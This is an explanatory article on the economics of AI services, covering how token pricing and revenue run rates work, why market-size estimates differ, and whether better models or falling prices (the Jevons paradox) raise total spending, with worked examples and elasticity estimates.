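# Does spending on AI keep rising as models improve? Usage, new products and the record of past forecasts

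## How AI services are priced and how spending on them is counted

AI services are products through which people and companies use an artificial intelligence model that runs on someone else's computers. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Businesses also buy coding assistants, agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, calling a model repeatedly and using other software) and direct access to models for use in their own products. The research newsletter Exponential View estimates that spending on generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images, came to about $110 billion outside China in the year to June 2026. Twelve months at June's pace would come to $175 billion. Azeem Azhar, the newsletter's founder, gave these figures in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a 2026 podcast interview.

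People disagree about whether spending on AI will keep rising as models improve. Some expect better models to take on more paid work, while others expect price competition, budget limits or weak returns to stop the rise. People on both sides often confuse three amounts: how much customers use AI, how much they pay for it, and how much any one seller earns. These amounts can easily change independently. A customer on a fixed monthly fee can double their use without paying more, and total spending can grow while one seller loses business to another.

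### From tokens to a bill

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually parts of words. In English, a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Software developers who connect their own programs to a model pay by the token, and sellers quote prices per million tokens. Output costs more than input, five times as much on Anthropic's current models. Text that the model processed recently and the seller has kept in a cache costs a small fraction of the normal input rate.

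Take an hour of programming work in which the model reads 50,000 tokens (some 37,500 words) and writes 15,000. The list price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The bill is then:

- input: 50,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.40
- output: 15,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.60
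- total: $1.00

If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, at $0.20 per million, the total drops to about 69 cents. The choice of model affects the total far more. The same tokens would cost just over one cent on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on OpenAI's price list for large business customers, and $1.88 on GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life-sciences model on the same list. A dollar an hour is much less than a programmer's wage, but Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to run for days and to coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. At a dollar an hour each, a thousand sessions running at once would cost $1,000 an hour.

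Most individuals pay for AI through a subscription, a flat monthly fee for use up to some limit, rather than a price per token. Anthropic's subscriptions ranged from $20 to $200 a month in March 2026, according to *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics. With a per-seat licence, an employer pays a fixed fee for each employee who has an account. Usage-based pricing charges for the amount of AI used, usually per token. There are also hybrids. Some customers buy credits in advance and draw on them as they use the service. Others commit to a minimum monthly spend in return for a lower rate per token, or pay a subscription plus a usage charge. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot comes close to this last arrangement, with a monthly allowance and then a fixed price for each further request.

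The economists at TSE explain this mix of pricing as a way to sort customers. A seller cannot observe what a customer's tasks are worth to that customer, so it offers a menu of options and lets people choose by how much they expect to use. Heavy users pay more in total but less per token. Developers face the same list price per token at any volume, which the economists read as a sign that sellers are putting growth ahead of profit. However, Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, so its largest customers may pay less than the published rate.

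Whether extra use raises a customer's spending depends on how the service is priced. A customer on a flat fee pays nothing more for extra tokens until they reach the plan's limit, and the seller bears the cost of producing them. Under usage-based pricing, the customer pays for every token. In its price list for large customers, OpenAI now charges for chat by the token instead of by the message, as part of a wider move in 2026 towards metered pricing.

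### Price, quantity and a better product

Spending equals price times quantity. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sold at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers would have to buy 25% more tokens to spend as much as before, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

How much more customers buy when prices fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. A price cut raises spending if elasticity is above 1, lowers it if elasticity is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if elasticity is exactly 1. If elasticity is a constant *e*, quantity is proportional to price raised to the power −*e*, and spending to price raised to the power 1 − *e*. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 20% price cut therefore raises quantity by 40% and spending by 12%. With an elasticity of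 0.5, the same cut raises quantity by only 12% and lowers spending by 11%.

All this describes a movement along the demand curve, the schedule of how much customers would buy at each price, with the product unchanged. An improvement in the product shifts the whole curve, so that customers want more at any given price. OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol in the autumn of 2026 is a fairly clean example of a movement along the curve, because only the price changed. Claude Opus 4.1 is an example of a shift. Anthropic lists it at the same $15 and $75 as Opus 4, the version before it, so a lower price cannot explain any extra demand for it.

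Most launches combine a lower price with a better model. Fable 5.2 was cheaper than Fable 5.1 and scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, up from 17.9%. If customers doubled their purchases after such a launch, analysts couldn't calculate the price elasticity of demand from that increase, because an unknown part of it would come from the better model. The difference matters for forecasts because an increase in demand at an unchanged price always raises spending, whereas a price cut raises it only if elasticity is above 1.

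Another difficulty is that sellers charge for tokens, while customers want finished work. OpenAI promises that its November 2026 models will give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The token price fell as well. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Astra, the stronger of the two models, at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. If a task also needed a quarter fewer tokens of each kind, its cost would fall by 40%, twice the cut in the token price. But setting a model to reason for longer can raise the bill by using more tokens, even though the price per token stays the same. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how much work AI does, and token prices to what that work costs.

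### What a seller's revenue figure means

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned in a past period under accounting rules. OpenAI is private, as Anthropic was until it listed its shares in November 2026, and for most of the boom both reported run rates instead. A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says the usual method is to multiply the latest month by twelve.

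A fast-growing company's annualized run rate can be far above its actual revenue. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story. Four such quarters would total about $27 billion, but the run rate for September was almost $50 billion because sales grew quickly over the summer. The run rate is what OpenAI would take in over the next year if every month matched September. OpenAI had not yet earned that much in any twelve months.

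Multiplying one month's revenue by twelve can also exaggerate one-off spending. Willison cites an anonymous consultant's account, published by the news site Axios, of a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' Claude licences. In a run rate, that bill would count as $6 billion. Companies also don't all use the same formula. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage based on recent data, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

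The September figure also depended on the accounting method. On 29 September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave it as $50 billion. The first figure was gross revenue and the second was net.

When a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon that rents out computing power, the model's maker can record the sale in two ways. Under gross accounting, it records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. Under net accounting, it records only its own share as revenue. Anthropic uses the gross method. OpenAI uses the net method for certain partner sales, but had converted its revenue figure to a gross basis because investors wanted to compare it with Anthropic's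 on the same terms. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who has to deliver the product.

The effect of the accounting method depends on the partner's cut. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and such sales made up half its revenue in 2025, so switching to the net method would have lowered that year's total by about 8%. A commission of that size is too small to explain the gap in OpenAI's figures. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue had come through partners at that rate, $50 billion net would be only about $60 billion gross. OpenAI probably counts a much smaller share of some partner sales as revenue, or none at all.

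Gross revenue is the better measure of how much customers spend. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same standard list price from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, so the customer pays the same amount whichever company sells it. Net revenue is closer to what the seller earns. Adding companies' figures together can count spending twice, because the model maker's gross revenue and the cloud provider's AI revenue may both include the same $100 of customer spending.

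### Why estimates of the market differ fortyfold

Published estimates of the whole AI market for 2025 range from $37 billion, by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, to $1.478 trillion, by the research firm Gartner, with an estimate by another research firm, IDC, in between. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, found that the estimates differ because the forecasters were counting different things. He also calculated his own total from company filings and dollar amounts that executives had disclosed. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) instead used survey responses from buyers in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

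| Estimate | Amount | Period and place | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, in Dubach | $37 billion | 2025, US | What businesses class as generative AI in their own budgets |
| Dubach | $63–73 billion | Annual pace as of May 2026, worldwide | Business AI revenue backed by filings or executives' dollar figures, less overlaps |
| Exponential View, in Excess Returns | $110 billion | Year to June 2026, excluding China | Business and consumer spending on generative AI, plus AI developers' payments for training capacity; no chip purchases |
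| Barrero and colleagues | $280 billion | Plans for 2026, US private firms | Software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and IT support |
| IDC, in Dubach | $307 billion | 2025, worldwide | AI software, services and hardware sold as business systems |
| Gartner, in Dubach | $1,478 billion | 2025, worldwide | All AI spending, including chips, servers and the full price of devices with AI features |

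Gartner's total is a poor measure of demand for AI services because it includes the full price of devices with AI features, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200. In the breakdown that Dubach reproduces, smartphones are the largest item at $298 billion, while generative AI models account for $14.2 billion, less than 1% of the total. Gartner forecasts $2.5 trillion for 2026 using this broad definition.

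Dubach's own figure is deliberately low, because he means it as a floor for lenders who want revenue they can trace. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because their numbers were private companies' claims. It also subtracts $11 billion from Microsoft's AI revenue for overlap with OpenAI's, although the total excludes OpenAI's revenue, so the $11 billion is not counted at all. The "filings-based" figure is also not entirely recognised revenue, since several of its largest entries, including Microsoft's, are run rates.

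Exponential View's estimate comes closest to measuring what customers pay for AI services. Its researchers estimated the sales of about a thousand companies, then subtracted the payments between them. If a customer pays Anthropic $10 and Anthropic pays part of it to Google for computing, the $10 counts once. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* gives the split for the first quarter of 2026. Of the $30 billion customers paid, application makers kept $2.5 billion, model makers $5 billion and data-centre operators $22.5 billion. The estimate's weaknesses are that it relies partly on press leaks and on the team's own financial models of companies that do not report AI separately, and that it includes training costs, which developers can pay with investors' money.

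The Atlanta Fed's $280 billion estimate is average planned spending of $2,068 per employee multiplied by the number of private-sector employees outside farming. More than half of the firms expected to spend $200 per employee or less, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. The researchers also capped the most extreme answers. Without the cap, the average would be $3,108 and the national estimate about $420 billion, so a few very heavy spenders can raise the estimate by half.

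Growth rates are reliable only when the figures compared come from the same series. Firms in the Fed's survey, asked about 2025 and 2026 in the same words, reported a planned spending increase of about 50%. Comparing Menlo's figure of $37 billion for American businesses in 2025 with the Fed's $280 billion for 2026 would imply a more than sevenfold increase.

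## The case that better models raise spending

American firms planned to increase their AI spending by 50% in 2026, and one explanation is that the models got better. A model that usually fails at a task is worth little to customers. As models improve, they become good enough for work that employers now pay people to do. If this explanation is right, spending should keep rising as long as models improve and there is still valuable work they can't do.

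Harrison Rolfes, an analyst who covers Anthropic for the research firm PitchBook, credits the company's growth to its coding agent, Claude Code, and to businesses that have moved from isolated experiments to routine use. "More customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps," Rolfes says in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and the bill rises with the number of tokens per task. The interview dates from before Anthropic listed its shares.

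Anthropic also ties its future to the quality of its models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. That claim concerns one seller's revenue, not total spending. Anthropic also has an interest in investors believing that demand will grow. It was selling shares to the public through its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

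### The success threshold

Suppose a task is worth $50 to a business if a model succeeds and nothing if it fails. The seller charges $5 per attempt, and an employee spends $20 worth of time checking each result, whether or not it is correct. If the model succeeds with probability *s*, the business gains 50*s* − 25 dollars per attempt on average, so it profits only if the model succeeds more than half the time.

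- At 45% success, the average result is 0.45 × $50 − $25 = −$2.50, and the business buys nothing.
- At 60% success, it is 0.60 × $50 − $25 = $5.00, and the business pays the seller $5.

A gain of 15 percentage points raises spending on this task from zero to $5, though a larger gain, from 20% to 45%, would not have raised it at all. The price stays the same, so the demand curve has shifted, rather than spending having changed through a movement along it.

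The break-even success rate is the cost of an attempt, including checking, divided by the value of the result. At the same $25 cost, the rate is 25% for a task worth $100 and 83% for one worth $30. Longer tasks are usually worth more and cost more in AI use, so each one adds more to spending once models succeed often enough to break even on it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use agents, reports how often agents complete delegated tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The table combines these real rates with invented costs, with a person's time valued at $100 an hour.

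| Task | Value | AI bill | Checking | Break-even success | March success | October success | AI spending per task, March to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 hours | $300 | $40 | $80 | 40% | 23% | 46% | $0 to $40 |
| About 6 hours | $600 | $80 | $160 | 40% | 13% | 35% | $0 to $0 |

At these costs, a business would have started buying the three-hour tasks between March and October. The six-hour tasks would still not be worth delegating, but raising the success rate another six percentage points would make them so, adding $80 of spending on each. This is the strongest form of the case for continued growth, because the tasks that become worth delegating later also cost more.

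OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so success rates may have improved partly because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate. Supervision can also cost more than the table assumes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, covering an earlier OpenAI report from September, notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If checking and intervening on the six-hour task cost $250 instead of $160, the break-even rate would be 55%.

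The argument weakens once success is nearly certain. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% on the $50 task makes the business $2 better off per attempt, but it still pays $5, and every business with that task was already buying. The seller could try to raise the price, since the task would be worth delegating at anything up to $29.50, but that works only if no rival offers a similar model for less.

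Better models can reduce spending on work that models already do. If each attempt costs $5 and a business retries after every failure, a finished task costs an average of $10 at a 50% success rate and about $5.26 at 95%. If a new model also uses half the tokens at the same token price, each attempt costs $2.50. The lower bill attracts a few new buyers, because the break-even success rate falls from 50% to 45%, but existing buyers spend half as much.

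For total spending to keep growing, then, better models have to make other tasks worth delegating. Some of these may be small. A business that trusts the model enough to check only one result in ten would spend an average of $2 per task on checking instead of $20, and could then profitably delegate tasks worth just over $7. Others will be longer and more valuable. How much spending each improvement adds depends on how many tasks are just beyond what current models can do, and nobody has a good count of those.

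### Why agents use more tokens per task

A chatbot usually calls the model once to answer a question. An agent might call it many times as it reads a file, decides on a change, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. Each call has to include what has happened so far, so the model processes the same text repeatedly.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, each step adds 2,000 more, and the model rereads everything so far at each step. Over ten steps it reads 140,000 tokens in total. Quadrupling the steps to forty raises the total to 1.76 million, more than twelve times as many.

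Longer tasks raise spending, but spending can grow much more slowly than the number of tokens, because most of this text is repeated and qualifies for the lower cached rate. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, the input costs about 21 cents for ten steps and $1.00 for forty. Without the cache, it would cost $1.12 for ten and $14.08 for forty.

Longer reasoning also adds to the bill, because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer and customers pay for that text as output. A 500-token answer from Fable 5.2 costs 2 cents, or 42 cents if the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The customer may be glad to pay the extra 40 cents if the reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one.

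*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes how quickly people took up longer tasks in 2026. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and they studied use of its coding and work agent, Codex. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Over roughly the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week.

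Token use grew even more inside OpenAI. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. People gave agents more tasks and each task used more tokens, but OpenAI's figures are monthly totals per person and don't separate the two effects.

### Quality in the demand function

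Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, put model quality directly into a demand function. They wanted to know how much a profit-seeking company should spend on training, the process that creates a model, and for that they needed a rule linking quality to revenue. Theirs is:

*p* = ω*f*(*q*) − δ*t*

Here *p* is the price per token, *t* is the number of tokens sold and *q* is the model's quality. The function *f* rises with quality, and ω and δ are positive constants. The term ω*f*(*q*) is the highest price at which anyone would buy a token, and δ determines how much the company has to lower its price to sell more tokens. A better model raises the whole demand line.

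In a small example of the effect on spending, price is in dollars per million tokens, quantity is in millions of tokens, δ is 1, and the cost of running the model is ignored.

- With ω*f*(*q*) at 10, the company earns most by charging $5. It sells 5 million tokens, and customers spend $25.
- A better model raises ω*f*(*q*) to 12. The best price is now $6, the company sells 6 million tokens, and customers spend $36.
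- If the company keeps the price at $5 instead, it sells 7 million tokens, and customers spend $35.

So a 20% rise in the top price raises spending by 40% or more, whether or not the company charges extra for the better model. But Hao and Merrill assume a monopoly. If competition pushed the price of the better model down to $2 per million tokens, customers would buy 10 million tokens and spend $20, less than they spent on the old model.

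The function *f* comes from a threshold argument much like the one about the $50 task. Each potential customer pays for the model only if its quality reaches that customer's minimum. Hao and Merrill assume that the number of customers with minimum quality *q* follows a power law, proportional to 1/*q*^(1+γ), so γ (gamma) controls how quickly the number of new customers falls as quality improves. They also assume that the top price is proportional to the number of customers whose minimum the model has met.

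If γ is −1, every unit of added quality brings in the same number of new customers, however good the model already is. If γ is 0, the number per unit halves each time quality doubles. Hao and Merrill treat 0 as a weak starting assumption, and at that value AI companies already spend more on training than would maximise their profit. They calculate that the current growth in training spending would be rational if γ were about −0.77, which would mean that doubling quality reduces the number of new customers per unit by only about 15%.

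Hao and Merrill worked backwards from training budgets and did not observe any purchases, so their result is better evidence of what AI companies need to be true than of what customers want. A γ of −0.77 means either that demand for quality barely tapers off or that the companies are investing too much. The result also assumes that computing power is the main limit on training. When they assume that companies are short of data instead, the current growth in training budgets does not maximise profit.

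### Evidence that buyers upgrade

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases using daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. They checked many of their findings against data from Microsoft's cloud service. They measured model quality with an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills. Three of the four authors have positions at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to AI models.

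Over 2025, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly flat, at about $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The median intelligence score of the tokens they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44, on a scale where the best model available at the end of the year scored a little over 0.7.

The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Customers could have kept that quality and paid far less, but on average they chose better models at about the same price per token as before. When the average price per token holds steady, spending rises in line with the number of tokens used.

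Better models also tended to cost more than others on sale at the same time. In December 2025, an intelligence score 0.01 higher was associated with a price about 4% higher, so a model scoring 0.44 would typically cost about 70% more than one scoring 0.30. The relationship was loose, though, as the score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices.

The clearest upgrades were among programmers. Their most-used model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release. Most of the use of new versions of Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, replaced use of older Sonnets. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost nearly the same per token, so a programmer who switched and did the same work with the same number of tokens spent about as much as before. This kind of upgrade raises spending only if people give the new model more work because it is better.

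The average price per token may have fallen over the year rather than stayed flat, because discounts for cached text became more common and Demirer and colleagues couldn't see them. The rise in the median score could partly reflect a change in who was buying. Programming made up nearly half of recent use and had the highest average score of any category, 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. If programmers' share of tokens grew, the median would rise even if nobody switched models. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly app developers, many at start-ups, who probably try new models sooner than a bank or an insurer would.

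Still, the evidence fits the view that many buyers use progress in AI to get better quality rather than to lower their bills. The evidence is weaker for trivia and marketing tasks, where users had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model. Most tokens also still came from models well below the frontier.

### How much AI OpenAI's own researchers use

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to the company's November report. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year, more than most companies pay a programmer. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

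The median researcher's use rose from $14 a day in late March to more than $600 by mid-August, according to figures that Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies, took from OpenAI's September report. By October it had reached $2,400, about 170 times the March figure. The rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits the finding of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI.

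Part of the increase came from running more agents for longer. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked, and by October they worked 5.7. But the dollar value of use grew about fourfold over those two months, while running time nearly doubled. Each hour of agent work therefore seems to have become about twice as expensive, possibly because agents were using more tokens or more expensive models. The comparison is rough because the dollar figures are medians and the October running time is an average.

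If other companies' employees worked this way, spending on AI would be many times what it is now. But there are several reasons not to expect OpenAI's figures to apply to them.

The $2,400 measures use. OpenAI multiplied its researchers' tokens by the prices it charges customers, but no researcher or customer paid that amount. OpenAI bore only the cost of the computing, which is probably well below the list price. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic keeps about 44% of its revenue after the direct costs of providing its service. If OpenAI's list prices carried the same margin, $2,400 of use would cost it about $1,340.

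According to eWeek, OpenAI's available computing power also grew substantially over the period of the September report, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise in research activity came from agents. Researchers whose employer owns the model face very different limits on how much they can use it from a manager with an annual software budget. Mink, writing about the same report, points out that AI companies get powerful models early and have large budgets for running them, so their staff have time to build their work around a model before customers can buy it.

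AI research also suits agents well because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments, and OpenAI's researchers know more than almost anyone about how to use them. A faster experiment may lead to a better model that OpenAI can sell to millions of customers. Most other employers gain less from an extra hour of agent work, so they have less reason to pay for it.

OpenAI asked 101 people what access to these agents was worth to them. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months with frontier agents. This is strong evidence of enthusiasm, but the trade was hypothetical. Some of the staff OpenAI interviewed also complained about the agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop", careless machine-made work that someone then has to sort through.

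Outside OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found the same move towards agents, especially within organisations, but take-up was lower and more uneven. Firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey planned to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in all of 2026, which is less than the median OpenAI researcher used in a day.

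## The case that falling prices raise spending

Spending on AI could also rise because AI gets cheaper, even if the models stop improving. Du (2026), of Wuhan University, finds that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, although prices for flagship models show no steady decline. A price cut leads people to use AI for more work, and total spending rises if the new work costs more than the price cut saves on existing work. Executives and investors usually call this the Jevons paradox.

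### Jevons and the price of coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines would not save Britain's coal. He pointed out that James Watt's steam engine had got more work out of each tonne, yet Britain burned more coal than before because steam power had become cheap enough for more purposes. "The very contrary is the truth," Jevons wrote of the idea that economical use of fuel reduces consumption, in a passage reprinted in Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*.

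John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), but ecological economists still regard Jevons's chapter on fuel efficiency as pioneering.

Jevons wrote about tonnes of coal rather than money, but his argument also applies to spending. Suppose a new engine does twice as much work per tonne and the price of coal stays the same, so the price of work halves. If customers then want twice as much work, coal use doesn't change. If they want three times as much, coal use and spending on coal both rise by half. In the AI version of the argument, computing power corresponds to coal, and tokens or finished tasks correspond to work.

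The argument became popular in AI in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it described as equal to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had reportedly developed it for a fraction of the cost, and technology shares fell sharply. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" in a post reported by Fortune (2025). He predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient.

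This was a convenient argument for Microsoft, which sells AI services. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), a commentary for economists, notes that the share prices of large technology companies depended on the belief that AI would bring them large profits. It questions whether demand would grow enough to make up for lower prices. Nadella's prediction was also about use, which rises after almost any price cut, even when spending doesn't.

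In *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this trend "Jevons paradox in action". The article's evidence is that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while an index of spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But Citadel Securities (2026) describes the index, compiled by the data company Silicon Data, as a measure of the price and mix of tokens. Such an index can rise because customers have moved to more expensive models, even if they buy no more tokens, so its doubling is better evidence of upgrading than of a Jevons effect.

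*Jevons or Bust*, by investors at the venture capital firm a16z, reports that in 2025 the price per token on OpenRouter fell to about a third of its February level while the number of tokens quintupled. This implies that spending rose by about two thirds. On whether the lower price caused the extra use, the investors write, "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell."

Even the fall in price is uncertain, because Demirer and colleagues found that the average price on OpenRouter stayed roughly flat in the same year. They used list prices, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) points out that these can differ from what customers pay.

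### The condition for spending to rise

Let *D*(*p*) be the number of tokens customers buy at price *p*, so that spending is *R* = *p* × *D*(*p*). The effect of a small change in price on spending is

d*R*/d*p* = *D*(*p*) + *p* × *D*′(*p*) = *D*(*p*) × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the price elasticity of demand, −*p* × *D*′(*p*)/*D*(*p*). After a price cut, the first term in the sum is the money lost on tokens that customers were buying anyway, and the second is the money gained from extra tokens. The gain outweighs the loss only if *e* is above 1.

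The table shows what a 90% price cut would do to a market where customers spend $100, if elasticity stays constant throughout the cut.

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Spending after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | $50 |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | $100 |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as many | $126 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | $316 |

If prices fell tenfold and elasticity were 0.7, Nadella would be right that use soars, but spending would still fall by half. At an elasticity of 1.1, spending would grow by 26%, and at 1.5 it would roughly triple.

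If prices fell a thousandfold, a demand elasticity of 0.9 would cut spending in half, while an elasticity of 1.1 would double it. Few estimates of demand are precise enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1. Some theorists assume that demand is elastic enough for spending to rise when prices fall, as Pass (2026) does in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, a model of blockchains that also run AI.

### Competing sellers of the same model

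To measure elasticity, researchers need prices that vary while the product stays the same. Demirer and colleagues found this variation among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many companies, called providers, run the same open-weight model and sell access to it at different prices. Closed models such as Claude cost nearly the same wherever customers buy them, so the researchers had to leave them out.

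The study used 32,539 observations from OpenRouter, each recording one provider's sales of one model on one day. It related the logarithm of tokens sold to the logarithm of price, so the coefficient on price is an elasticity with a minus sign. It also controlled for each provider's speed, the delay before an answer begins and the longest text it accepts. The estimate changed as the comparison was narrowed.

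| What the regression compares | Coefficient on price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All providers and models on the same day | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| As above, but holding the model fixed | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Providers of one model on one day, allowing for each provider's usual sales | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The −0.55 estimate is misleading because it compares weak models with strong ones, which cost more and still sell well. This makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Comparing sellers of the same model removes most of that problem and roughly doubles the estimate. Controlling for each provider's usual sales accounts for the possibility that cheaper sellers are also better in some way the researchers could not observe.

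An elasticity of 1.11 seems to barely meet the condition for a Jevons effect. With a standard error of 0.22, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.54. After a 90% price cut, spending could be anywhere from about half to three and a half times its old level.

The estimate is also too high for the market as a whole, because a provider that cuts its price takes some of its new customers from other providers. Suppose two providers each sell 100 million tokens at the same price. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 12 million more tokens, of which 10 million come from its rival and 2 million are new demand. The elasticity of demand for its own tokens is slightly above 1. If the rival then makes the same cut, it wins back the 10 million tokens and also gains 2 million of new demand. Together they now sell 204 million tokens at a price 10% lower. Use has risen by 2% and spending has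 fallen by about 8%, so the market's elasticity is only about 0.2.

The third regression can't detect growth in the market. It compares providers of one model on the same day, so if every provider cut its price at once and use of the model doubled, the doubling would not affect the estimate. Some of the measured switching between providers may also come from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when customers let it choose the provider.

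For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues see "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" in the short run. The market's price elasticity must be lower than the provider's, which is barely above 1.

Demirer and colleagues leave open how businesses respond to lower prices in the long run. A business might take months to decide whether to use AI in a product. It won't make that decision because of a single day's price drop, but it might after prices have fallen for a year. Daily data would miss that response, which the researchers think could help explain the enormous growth in tokens on OpenRouter.

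Some cheap models seem to have brought in new use. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same economists, looked at Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model. Its use grew quickly after its launch in February 2025, while none of the comparable models lost customers. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was new as well as cheap, and Fradkin warned that measuring the response to price requires observing a price change for a single model.

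### The GPT-5.6 discounts of 2026

OpenAI provided such a test in the summer of 2026. From 27 July to 14 August it sold two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price through OpenRouter. On 30 July it also cut its own list prices, by 20% for Terra and about 80% for Luna, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). With both cuts in place, OpenRouter's customers paid about 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, launched on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, so it is a useful control.

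OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra and 11% for Sol. At the new prices, spending rose by roughly 40% on Luna and more than doubled on Terra. If use of Luna and Terra would have grown 11% anyway, as Sol's did, the implied price elasticities are about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. This growth is consistent with OpenAI's earlier argument that the new list prices would make high-volume work economical at much greater scale.

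But much of this could again be switching. Terra and Luna went from 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from rival companies' share. Shares always add up to 100%, so they don't show how many of the tokens were new. Most rivals' token counts rose slightly during the discount, so either the cheap models mainly attracted new work, or they took work that would otherwise have made rivals grow faster. The half-price offer was also available only through OpenRouter, so some customers may have moved there from OpenAI's own platform.

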